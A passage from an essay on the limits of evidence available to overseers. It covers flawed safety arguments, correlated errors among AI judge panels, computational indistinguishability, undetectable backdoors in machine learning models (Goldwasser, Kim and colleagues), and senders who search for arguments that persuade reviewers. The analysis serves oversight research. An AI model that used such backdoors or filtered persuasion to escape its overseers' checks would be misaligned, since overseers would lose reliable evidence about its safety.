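where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flawed argument would be a much better explanation than bad luck.

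Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is extremely low, a flaw is more likely to mean the report understates the risk than overstates it, because almost any other value would be higher.

Even careful work sometimes goes wrong. One statistical model implied that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced the same scrutiny as the top ones. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Experts also make mistakes when lives are at stake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7.

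Their main example comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" and convert the whole Earth into it. They reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the galaxy without destroying the stars, and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance that it was flawed. It did contain a flaw. Even if such disasters were common, anyone asking the question would be on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years, during which the safety case had rested partly on the mistake. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even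 lower, under one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues then turned to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster had to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues thought nobody should assume such a low figure without giving reasons.

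Some physicists were much more confident. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the black-hole analysis, mentioned probabilities below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford. The overall risk could be that low only if the chance that both the argument was wrong and the Earth would be destroyed was also below 10^-40, and no record of past arguments could be long enough to establish this.

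### How sure can anyone be that 53 is prime?

If any argument might be flawed, perhaps nobody should be extremely sure of anything. Yudkowsky argued in *Infinite Certainty* that someone who is 99.99 per cent sure of a statement should be able to make 10,000 independent statements with the same confidence and be wrong roughly once. He thought this might be possible for statements like "2 + 2 = 4", but not for ones like "53 is a prime number".

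Peter de Blanc's (2008) blog post, also called *Infinite Certainty*, records an online chat that shows the danger. One person agreed to pay $100 if 7 turned out not to be prime, then made the same promise about one number after another. They refused to bet on 27, 33, 39 and 49, but accepted 51, which is 3 × 17.

The loser of that bet had stopped checking, though. A composite number below 64 must have a prime factor below 8, so checking 53 takes only four divisions, by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and none of them divides it exactly. Someone who works through this carefully could reasonably be more than 99.99 per cent sure that 53 is prime. Stuart Armstrong replied to Yudkowsky that someone can be this sure of one statement without being able to think of 9,999 others that are equally secure. Yudkowsky's test partly measures how careless people become when they write long lists.

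The forum user komponisto defended extreme confidence more generally in *Advancing Certainty*. Komponisto argued that a probability measures the strength of the evidence, so doubts about a model need evidence like any other belief. Komponisto did not think scientists' past errors were enough, because scientists can find their mistakes and stop making them, much as programmers debug code. Komponisto would accept a probability of 10^-50 from a careful calculation unless there was a better reason to distrust it than vague unease.

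Scott Alexander used the same reasoning as Ord and colleagues in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagined an election model that gives the incumbent a greater than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Someone who knew nothing else about the election should be much less confident than that, because the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than one in a billion.

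Komponisto is right that doubt needs reasons, but the error rates of past arguments usually provide one, unless there is evidence that the new argument is more reliable. Removing known mistakes does not show how many unknown ones remain. The people who made the strange-matter argument had not thought of the flaw in it.

However, an unreliable argument does not make every conclusion equally uncertain. In the discussion below *Advancing Certainty*, one commenter described an apparent paradox. Nobody could make a million varied statements as secure as "I will not win the lottery" without a mistake, and the jackpot is more than a million times the price of a ticket. The commenter reasoned that if people can't be more than 99.9999 per cent sure of losing, they should play. But a mistake about the lottery would not make any particular ticket likely to win. Alexander points out that if he has misunderstood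 how the lottery works, his error is as likely to have overstated a given player's chances as to have understated them. In Ord and colleagues' notation, the probability that the argument is wrong, P(not A), might be one in a thousand, while the probability that a given ticket wins if it is wrong, P(X | not A), is still around one in a hundred million.

The probability that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth if the safety argument failed is much harder to estimate. Komponisto thinks people take the possibility too seriously because someone has suggested it, while Ord and colleagues think a low estimate needs its own justification. This seems to be their main disagreement, and checking the original argument would not settle it.

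The lottery also shows how to count faults when calculating f. Suppose that 10 per cent of lottery announcements are wrong, and that the errors fall evenly across a million numbers. If a particular number has not won, the probability that a mistaken announcement names it is only about one in ten million. An announcement that it has won therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 9 million, which turns odds of a million to one against into 9 to 1 in favour. The same error rate would weaken the evidence much more if the announcer could say only "yes" or "no", because every error about a losing number would then be a "yes".

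### Independent checks and common causes

Two checks that fail independently can provide stronger evidence together than either can alone. If they accept a false claim with probabilities f1 and f2, both accept it with probability f1 × f2, so their joint likelihood ratio is at most 1 ÷ (f1 × f2). Three independent checks that each accept a false claim once in 1,000 times could provide a likelihood ratio of up to a billion.

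A common-cause failure is a single fault that makes several checks go wrong together. If it occurs with probability c, no combination of those checks can give a ratio greater than 1 ÷ c. When c is one in 100,000, a second check raises the maximum ratio from about 1,000 to about 91,000, but a third raises it only to just under 100,000.

The forum post *the dangers of zero and one* asks whether anyone could be 99.99 per cent sure that 1159 is prime. A commenter proposed writing a program to check it, looking it up in a table and applying a mathematical test by hand. The commenter put the program's chance of failure well below 1 in 1,000 and the table's well below 1 in 100. If those two checks are independent, they alone allow a ratio of 100,000. The commenter thought all three were close to independent except where "what's wrong is your brain". The commenter admitted to not having checked 1159,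 which is not prime because it equals 19 × 61.

The black-hole analysis for the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments in a similar way. It first gave reasons to think that any black holes the collider made would evaporate at once. It then argued that black holes which did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have captured some made by cosmic rays, without coming to harm. Finally, it showed that if black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues thought the combination significantly stronger than any of its parts. It is still weaker than multiplying the arguments' separate chances of error would suggest, because the same two people wrote all three.

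The mathematicians who checked November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis also had to consider common causes of error. Running proof-checking programs written in different languages guards against a bug in any one of them. But a wrongly worded theorem would pass every program, so experts had to examine the statement separately.

In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and a majority vote decides the output. Software engineers once hoped that using independent versions would give them very reliable programs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions, written by programmers at two universities, on a million test inputs, and more than one version failed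 on 1,255 of those inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the versions as extremely reliable individually, but reports substantially more joint failures than independence would predict.

The programmers could make the same mistakes without talking to one another. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the joint failures to shared readings of an ambiguous specification, similar designs and similar habits of reasoning. Eckhardt and Lee had shown that independent work does not guarantee independent failures; *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) summarises their theory.

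A simple example shows why. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are tricky, each programmer's version has a 10 per cent chance of failing on a tricky input, and no version fails on the rest. Each version fails on one input in 1,000, so independence would predict that two versions fail together on one in a million. In fact, they fail together on one in 10,000:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

The second version still makes an undetected failure ten times rarer, but independence would have made it a thousand times rarer.

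Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson said that their critics had misdescribed their work and that they had tested only whether the failures were statistically independent. Their result does not show that extra versions are useless. Les Hatton later found that several versions can still give worthwhile gains when their failures are correlated.

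### Panels of AI judges

AI developers often use language models to judge the output of other language models, and some take a vote among several judges to reduce mistakes. Voting works well only if the judges make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often make the same ones, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or architecture.

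Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. In the main task, each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The panel's majority was right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as the best single model. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same individual error rates reached 94 per cent.

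Unanimous verdicts were more reliable, but still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Kohli calculates that if the judges had erred independently, only about 0.02 per cent of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. The odds that a unanimous verdict was right were therefore 10 to 1, instead of about 5,000 to 1. If AI reviewers of ciphers shared their errors to the same extent, their unanimous approval would not be nearly enough for a government that needed odds of 1,000 to 1 to adopt a new cipher.

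Kohli summarises the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together, the panel is worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. As n grows, the formula approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step made the correlation slightly higher, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse than a simple majority on another.

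The nine models were worth only 2.7 independent judges even on questions where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. Some of the correlation might still come from ambiguous questions, where the human majority is not clearly right. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many independent votes as the AI panel. This probably overstates the independence of human panels, because Kohli simulated them by drawing labels at random from the whole pool of answers, which leaves out the habits and background that members of a real panel would share.

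More capable models do not solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. By the same formula, the three provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies did not help much either, since errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between three models from Google.

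Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with smaller, openly available ones, with an average correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were also less accurate. On one set of questions, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different companies. On a harder set, the mixed panel did best. Adding independent judges helps an overseer only if those judges are also reasonably accurate.

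*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Because the mistakes were concentrated on one attractive wrong answer, agreement was weaker evidence than it would have been if they had been scattered among the options, as with the lottery numbers. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

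In *STRIVE* (2026), errors had a correlation of 0.49 among judges that met the paper's quality threshold, but only 0.27 between those judges and the ones that did not. A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialised decision model was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

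An overseer can't always detect shared faults by measuring the average correlation between judges' votes. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers on a fifth of the questions. They chose questions where judges biased by the order of the responses already favoured the option that would become wrong. The panel's majority decisions became less reliable, but the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07. By the formula, the ten judges were now equivalent to 6.0 independent ones, up from 3.4.

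## Evidence that is present but too costly to extract

A government deciding whether to adopt a new cipher may already have all the data it needs. A cipher is a fixed set of calculations, so its published specification determines whether a practical attack exists. With unlimited computing power, the government could try every possible attack and find out, but no real government could finish the search.

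The same thing happens with a single number. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, and the claim is that the smaller prime ends in 3. The number determines whether the claim is true, but no publicly known method could factor it on today's computers. An overseer who has only the number therefore learns almost nothing about the claim beyond what the number's last digit reveals. If a more capable system supplied the smaller prime, the overseer could confirm it with one division.

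### Information that ignores the cost of computing

Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, the average of log2(1 ÷ probability) over the possible outcomes. The mutual information between two things is the amount by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other. This measure doesn't account for how hard the learning is. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them.

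Xu, Zhao and colleagues propose a measure that depends on the observer. Let V be the set of prediction methods the observer can use. The V-entropy of an outcome Y is the lowest average of log2(1 ÷ the probability given to the true outcome) that any method in V achieves. The usable information, or V-information, that X provides about Y is

V-information = V-entropy of Y without X − V-entropy of Y with X

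If V contains every possible method, this equals Shannon's mutual information.

Suppose an enemy is equally likely to attack at dawn or at dusk, so an overseer starts with one bit of uncertainty, and the overseer then intercepts the encrypted order. An overseer with unlimited computing power can decrypt the order, so it provides one bit of usable information. An overseer who can't break the cipher still has only even odds of guessing the time, so the usable information is zero. If an ally decrypts the order for this second overseer, the usable information rises to one bit.

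The decryption adds no information by Shannon's measure, because no calculation on X can increase its mutual information with Y. This theorem is called the data processing inequality. Xu, Zhao and colleagues describe V-information as violating it. *Data Checklist* (2024) seems to give a better account, in which processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

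V-information can also be large in one direction and tiny in the other, whereas mutual information is always symmetric. Cryptographers rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but can't be reversed by any efficient method with more than a negligible chance of success. "Efficient" usually means that the running time is polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. An efficient observer can compute a one-way function's output from its input, but the output is nearly useless for finding the input.

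Usable information measures the reduction in uncertainty about a claim, so it cannot exceed one bit for a yes-or-no claim, however much evidence an overseer gathers. When usable information is zero, none of the overseer's methods can predict the answer better than the prior.

### When no affordable test can tell two sources apart

Suppose an overseer's data come from one source if a claim is true and from another if it is false. A test reads the data and either accepts or rejects the claim. Let a be the probability that it accepts a true claim and f its false-acceptance rate. The two sources have the property of computational indistinguishability if every test within the overseer's computing budget satisfies

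|a − f| ≤ ε

for some negligible ε. In cryptographers' usual definition, the budget is polynomial time. The sources depend on a secret key or seed of k bits, and ε has to shrink faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of k.

The two sources may produce completely different data, but every test that the overseer can run accepts true and false claims at almost the same rate. If the two rates differ by at most ε = 2^-40, or about one in a trillion, a test that accepts half of all false claims accepts at most 0.5 + 2^-40 of true ones. Its acceptance carries less than three trillionths of a bit of evidence.

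A stricter test does not escape this limit. For example, a test could guess the secret key at random and accept only if the guess worked. Acceptance would then be very strong evidence, but it would almost never happen. For an acceptance to carry even one bit, f must be at most half of a. Then a − f is at least a ÷ 2, so a cannot exceed 2ε. The overseer would get that one bit for at most about two true claims in a trillion.

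Collecting more data helps much less here than it does with noisy signals. If a computer can imitate both sources with little computation, then by a standard argument, m independent samples raise the limit on |a − f| to at most m × ε. If ε is about one in a trillion, a million samples raise the limit to at most about one in a million.

### A short seed and a long output

A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from fair coin tosses. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator has this property exactly when no efficient method can predict the next bit of its output noticeably better than by guessing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programming library JAX generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

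Suppose an overseer has a string of a million bits and knows the program for a generator with a 128-bit seed. The claim is that the string came from this generator, and the alternative is that it came from coin tosses. An unlimited overseer can run the generator on all 2^128 seeds and look for a match. If the claim is true, there will be one. If it is false, the probability of a match is at most

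2^128 ÷ 2^1,000,000 = 2^-999,872

so a match provides at least 999,872 bits of evidence.

A billion computers, each trying a billion seeds a second, would need about 11 trillion years to try every seed. If the generator is secure, a limited overseer has no feasible shortcut either and gets almost no evidence from the same million bits. Someone who knew the seed could settle the question by revealing it, because the overseer could then check it by running the program once.

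Finzi and colleagues measure what a limited observer can learn from data like this. They consider every program that can both generate samples and calculate their probabilities within a time limit T. For each program, they add its length in bits to the average of log2(1 ÷ p), where p is the probability it gives the data. The program with the smallest total is the best description available to the observer. Its length is the data's *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity, which measures the structure the observer can learn. The rest of the total is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

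For three sources of million-bit strings, the measures compare as follows:

| Source | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating 0s and 1s, starting with either | 1 bit | Very small | Very small |
| Fair coin tosses | 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Very small |
| Generator with a 128-bit seed | At most 128 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Very small |

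Finzi and colleagues prove the result in the last row for any secure generator and any polynomial-time observer. The generator's output contains at most 128 bits of real randomness, but to the observer it appears to contain nearly a million, with almost no structure it can learn.

Computer code and photographs of animals have much higher epiplexity, because they contain many patterns that an observer can learn and reuse. Another example is Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules decide which squares of a grid are filled at each step. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the rules, but a limited one does better by learning to recognise the objects that form on the grid and how they move.

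V-information is usually more relevant than epiplexity to an overseer judging a particular claim, because epiplexity counts all the structure an observer can learn from the data, whether or not it bears on the claim. A long safety report could have high epiplexity and still provide no usable information about whether the system is safe.

### Faults that no efficient examiner can find

The same limit applies to inspecting AI models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get whatever decision they want by altering an application very slightly. The company could sell this service to applicants.

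Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove two main results about such faults:

- Anyone who trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can add a backdoor that is undetectable from its answers. An efficient examiner who can only question the original model and the altered one will not find even a single input on which they differ, except with negligible probability. This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
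- For certain simple training methods, the backdoor remains undetectable even if the examiner sees the whole model and all its training data. One version assumes that some problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Another, for a simple kind of neural network, assumes that it is hard to find certain faint patterns in noisy data.

The first result covers any classifier, but an examiner who could inspect the model's internals might find the fault. The second result does not cover today's large language models, whose training is much more complicated.

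Where the theorem applies, a clean inspection provides almost no evidence against this kind of fault. Suppose a model has a 96 per cent chance of being sound, a 3 per cent chance of containing a crude fault and a 1 per cent chance of containing an undetectable one. If an inspection that would catch any crude fault finds nothing, the odds that the model is sound rise from 24:1 to 96:1, a gain of two bits. Further inspections would not raise the odds any higher.

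The theorem also limits what a certificate of safety can show. Suppose a training method produces only robust classifiers, meaning that no tiny change to an input can alter their decisions. Someone who can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method can make a classifier that no efficient examiner can tell apart from a robust one, even though a tiny change to any input can fool it. An efficient certifier that never approves the backdoored classifier can therefore almost never approve the robust one.

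Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that a backdoor based on digital signatures can survive if the bank trains the model a little more. Adding random noise to each application can stop the backdoor from working if the bank knows how large the secret alterations are, but a company that knew about the noise could design a backdoor to withstand it.

Sometimes the overseer can remove a fault without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods for this based on random self-reducibility, the property that one can work out the answer to any particular question from the answers to random ones. The defence depends on the true answers having a suitable structure, which the attacker cannot choose.

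Suppose, for example, that the true rule is linear, so that the right answer for x + r is the right answer for x plus the right answer for r. To find the answer for x, the overseer picks a random r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If the arithmetic wraps round like a clock's, each question is completely random on its own, even if an attacker chose x to trigger the backdoor. With a model that is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, the overseer's result is therefore wrong at most 2 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of nine tries with fresh values of r reduces the chance of error to less than one in two million.

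The overseer still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. Instead, it checks a different claim, that this particular answer is right, for which it can get about 21 bits of evidence. Many important decisions, probably including loan approvals, don't follow a rule with the structure this check requires.

### Limits that depend on unproved assumptions

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If they don't, there are no secure pseudorandom generators or digital signatures, and most of the limits above disappear. A proof that they exist would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. The P versus NP question was still publicly open on 28 November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported speculation about unpublished results in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

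Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP about formulas built from addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that researchers had considered VP ≠ VNP a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough for cryptography, because it would show only that some cases of a problem are hard, and a cipher needs nearly all randomly chosen cases to be hard.

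Researchers have believed many hardness assumptions mainly because nobody could refute them. Two of the best known were refuted in October. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The hypotheses held that no method could lower the exponents in their running times of about n² and n³ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 with an algorithm that Claude discovered.

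Ignoring constant factors, the new method for 3SUM saves only about 1 per cent of the work on a million numbers, and it would take about 10^376 numbers to save half. The method also does not weaken the kind of hardness that cryptographers need, since both problems could already be solved in polynomial time.

The refutation weakens the argument that a problem must be hard because experts have failed to solve it for decades. It also shows how assumptions can fail together. Researchers had proved that a fast method for one problem about triangles in networks would give fast methods for both 3SUM and shortest paths. They had taken this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams recall that "the evidence seemed good". When Claude found a fast method for a version of the triangle problem, this refuted the hypotheses that 3SUM and shortest paths are hard,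 along with several others.

Later that month, OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so an overseer with a real puzzle gains nothing from the algorithm.

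The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December matter more in practice because they affect cryptography in use. Encrypted messages that carried almost no usable information for anyone without the key may now carry some for those who know the new methods, although the messages have not changed. The formal definition of indistinguishability requires every efficient test to fail, including tests that nobody has discovered. If the new attacks are efficient in that sense, the systems never met the definition and were protected only because the attacks were unknown. The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods, so outsiders can't tell which assumptions have failed.

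The announcement does not show that one-way functions don't exist. According to the companies, the weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses are also separate from Anthropic's November results on lattices, the kind of mathematics behind one of the theorems on undetectable backdoors. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations against even the smallest versions of the current standards. The group found that Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for lattices without that structure, the kind the backdoor theorem uses.

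*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) concludes that the foundations of cryptography are not crumbling. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the review group also recommends continuing the move to the new standards. It advises combining systems that rest on different mathematics, which would reduce the risk that they all fail for the same reason.

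Undetectable faults could remain possible even if much of today's cryptography failed. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who welcomed AI attacks on new ciphers unless they undermine every hard problem or "we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt". Minicrypt is a hypothetical world in which one-way functions exist but public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key, is impossible. Digital signatures would still work there, so the backdoors that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues built from signatures would too, and an overseer who could only query a model still could not find them.

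A false hardness assumption makes no difference to an overseer until the overseer has a method that it has the resources to run. A bank can't inspect a model with an algorithm that nobody has discovered or that another organisation is keeping secret. Until the bank has a working method, it should give a clean inspection no more weight than if the assumption were true.

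## Evidence chosen by the party under examination

A bank that inspects a model for backdoors can decide where to look. Overseers often have less control, because the party under examination wrote the document they are reviewing. Suppose the developer of a replacement cipher sends the government a 50-page argument that it is secure, and reviewers find nothing wrong with it. The same 50 pages would be stronger evidence if a mathematician with no stake in the outcome had written them, because the developer wants approval, may have drafted many arguments, and has sent the one most likely to succeed.

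The government should therefore ask how likely it is that a developer who wanted approval could have produced an argument this convincing if the cipher were weak. That probability can be far higher than the chance that any single argument that a weak cipher is secure would convince the reviewers.

### What a selected fact is worth

Filtered evidence is evidence that someone selected because it supports a particular conclusion. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Each head is one bit of evidence for the heads-biased coin, and each tail is one bit against it. Somebody tosses the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. The value of this report depends on how the speaker chose those tosses:

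| Speaker's rule | Likelihood ratio for the heads-biased coin | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Choose three tosses in advance and report them, whatever they are | 8 to 1 | 3 |
| Report any three heads, if there are at least three | 1.4 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Report every head | 1 to 16 | −4 |

Under the last rule, the other seven tosses must have been tails, so a report that mentions only heads is evidence for the tails-biased coin.

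The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, the contestant should switch to door 3. If the host would have opened door 2 whatever was behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to have the prize. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the door with the prize, the contestant should keep door 1.

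*The Bottom Line* describes someone hired to argue that a particular box contains a diamond. In that essay's account, the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which box's owner paid more. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) replies that a convincing argument for a false claim is usually hard to make, so an arguer who convinces people has provided some evidence.

### Searching for an argument that works

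How much evidence the arguer has provided depends on how many arguments they could try. Let q be the probability that a random argument for a false claim persuades the overseer. It fails with probability 1 − q, so N independent arguments all fail with probability (1 − q)^N. If the sender can try them all and submit one that works,

false-acceptance rate = 1 − (1 − q)^N

For an overseer who falls for only 1 per cent of false arguments, this gives:

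| Arguments tried | False-acceptance rate | Evidence ceiling | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 to 1 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.5 to 1 | 3.4 |
| 69 | 50% | 2 to 1 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 1.007 to 1 | 0.01 |

The overseer is equally careful in every row. To keep a ceiling of 1,000 to 1 against a sender with 500 tries, the overseer could accept only about one false argument in 500,000.

A failed search is much more informative. Suppose an argument for a true claim persuades the overseer half the time. If a sender tries ten arguments and none works, that is evidence of more than 900 to 1 against the claim.

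The formula assumes that the sender can predict which arguments will persuade the overseer. If the sender has no idea, trying more of them doesn't help, and the false-acceptance rate stays at q. An overseer can get part of the way there by adding a check that the sender had no chance to rehearse, for example by picking an extra reviewer at random after the sender has submitted the argument. If a false argument that passes the first check passes the second with probability r, the rate becomes

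r × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

With r at 1 per cent, the ceiling never falls below 100 to 1, no matter how long the sender searched. This works only if the new reviewer doesn't share the first one's blind spots.

The tries must also succeed or fail independently. If the 500 drafts are versions of five ideas, and all the versions of an idea work or fail together, the exponent is 5 instead of 500 and the ceiling is about 20 to 1. An overseer who accepts only a few standard forms of argument can limit the search in this way. But a sender who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, because q rises from one try to the next.

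Finally, the formula assumes that the overseer doesn't see the failed arguments. With the same figures as before, one persuasive argument from a hidden search of ten is evidence of about 10 to 1 for the claim. If the overseer can see that the other nine failed, the ten results together are evidence of about 9 to 1 against it. Making the sender register a single argument in advance reduces N to 1. An overseer who doesn't know N has to average over its possible values, and the large ones have the most effect. If the sender is equally likely to have tried once or 500 times, the ceiling is 2 to 1.

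Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a real search in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants discussed British political issues with language models. In some conversations, the system generated at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With openly available models, this selection shifted opinions by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. A small model that had moved opinions by about 6 points moved them by about 9 with selection, as much as a far larger model.

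The same search added only about 0.6 points for leading commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were more alike, so there was less to choose between. A smaller gain is what one would expect when the tries aren't independent. The second model also had to guess what would persuade each person, so the experiment probably understates what a sender could achieve against a target it knows well.

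### When silence counts against the sender

An overseer can sometimes learn from what the sender leaves out. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that a sender may be unable to gain by withholding evidence. Suppose every company has taken a safety test with a score from 1 to 10, and all scores are equally likely. A company can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't fake the result. The argument then runs as follows:

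1. If silence revealed nothing, a regulator would assume that a silent company had the average score of 5.5. Companies with a 6 or more would therefore publish.
2. Silence would now imply a score from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so companies with a 4 or 5 would publish too.
3. The remaining scores would average 2, so companies with a 3 would publish.
4. That would leave only 1 and 2, so companies with a 2 would publish.

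Only the companies with the lowest score have no reason to publish, so the regulator can treat silence as a score of 1, a result economists call unravelling.

Unravelling requires the regulator to know that the company has a score, and to assume the worst about any company that hides it. Publishing the score must also cost the company nothing, and the company must always want to look as safe as possible. If publication would reveal trade secrets, for instance, even a company with a good score might withhold it.

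The argument fails when the overseer doesn't know what evidence exists. Suppose half of all companies never took the test, can't prove that they didn't, and are as safe on average as the rest. The regulator's best estimate for a silent company is then about 4.6. Companies with scores of 1 to 4 do better by staying silent, and only those with a 5 or more publish. Even if just one company in ten has no score, those with a 1 or a 2 still do better by staying silent.

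An overseer who sees three good safety results from a developer, but doesn't know how many tests it ran, can't tell whether those were its only tests or the best three of 500. If developers had to enter each test in a public register before running it, overseers would know which results were missing and could ask about them or hold them against the developer.

Courts instead rely on opposing sides. In theory, either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present any given piece of evidence, so the court sees all of it. Some researchers hope that debates between AI systems could work similarly. Yudkowsky thinks that two opposed arguers are almost as good as one honest investigator when the question is which of two boxes holds a diamond, but much less reliable when a problem has many sides and no obvious answer.

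### Choosing the test instead of the result

Even full disclosure does not protect an overseer if the sender designs the test. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate but must report the full outcome truthfully, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

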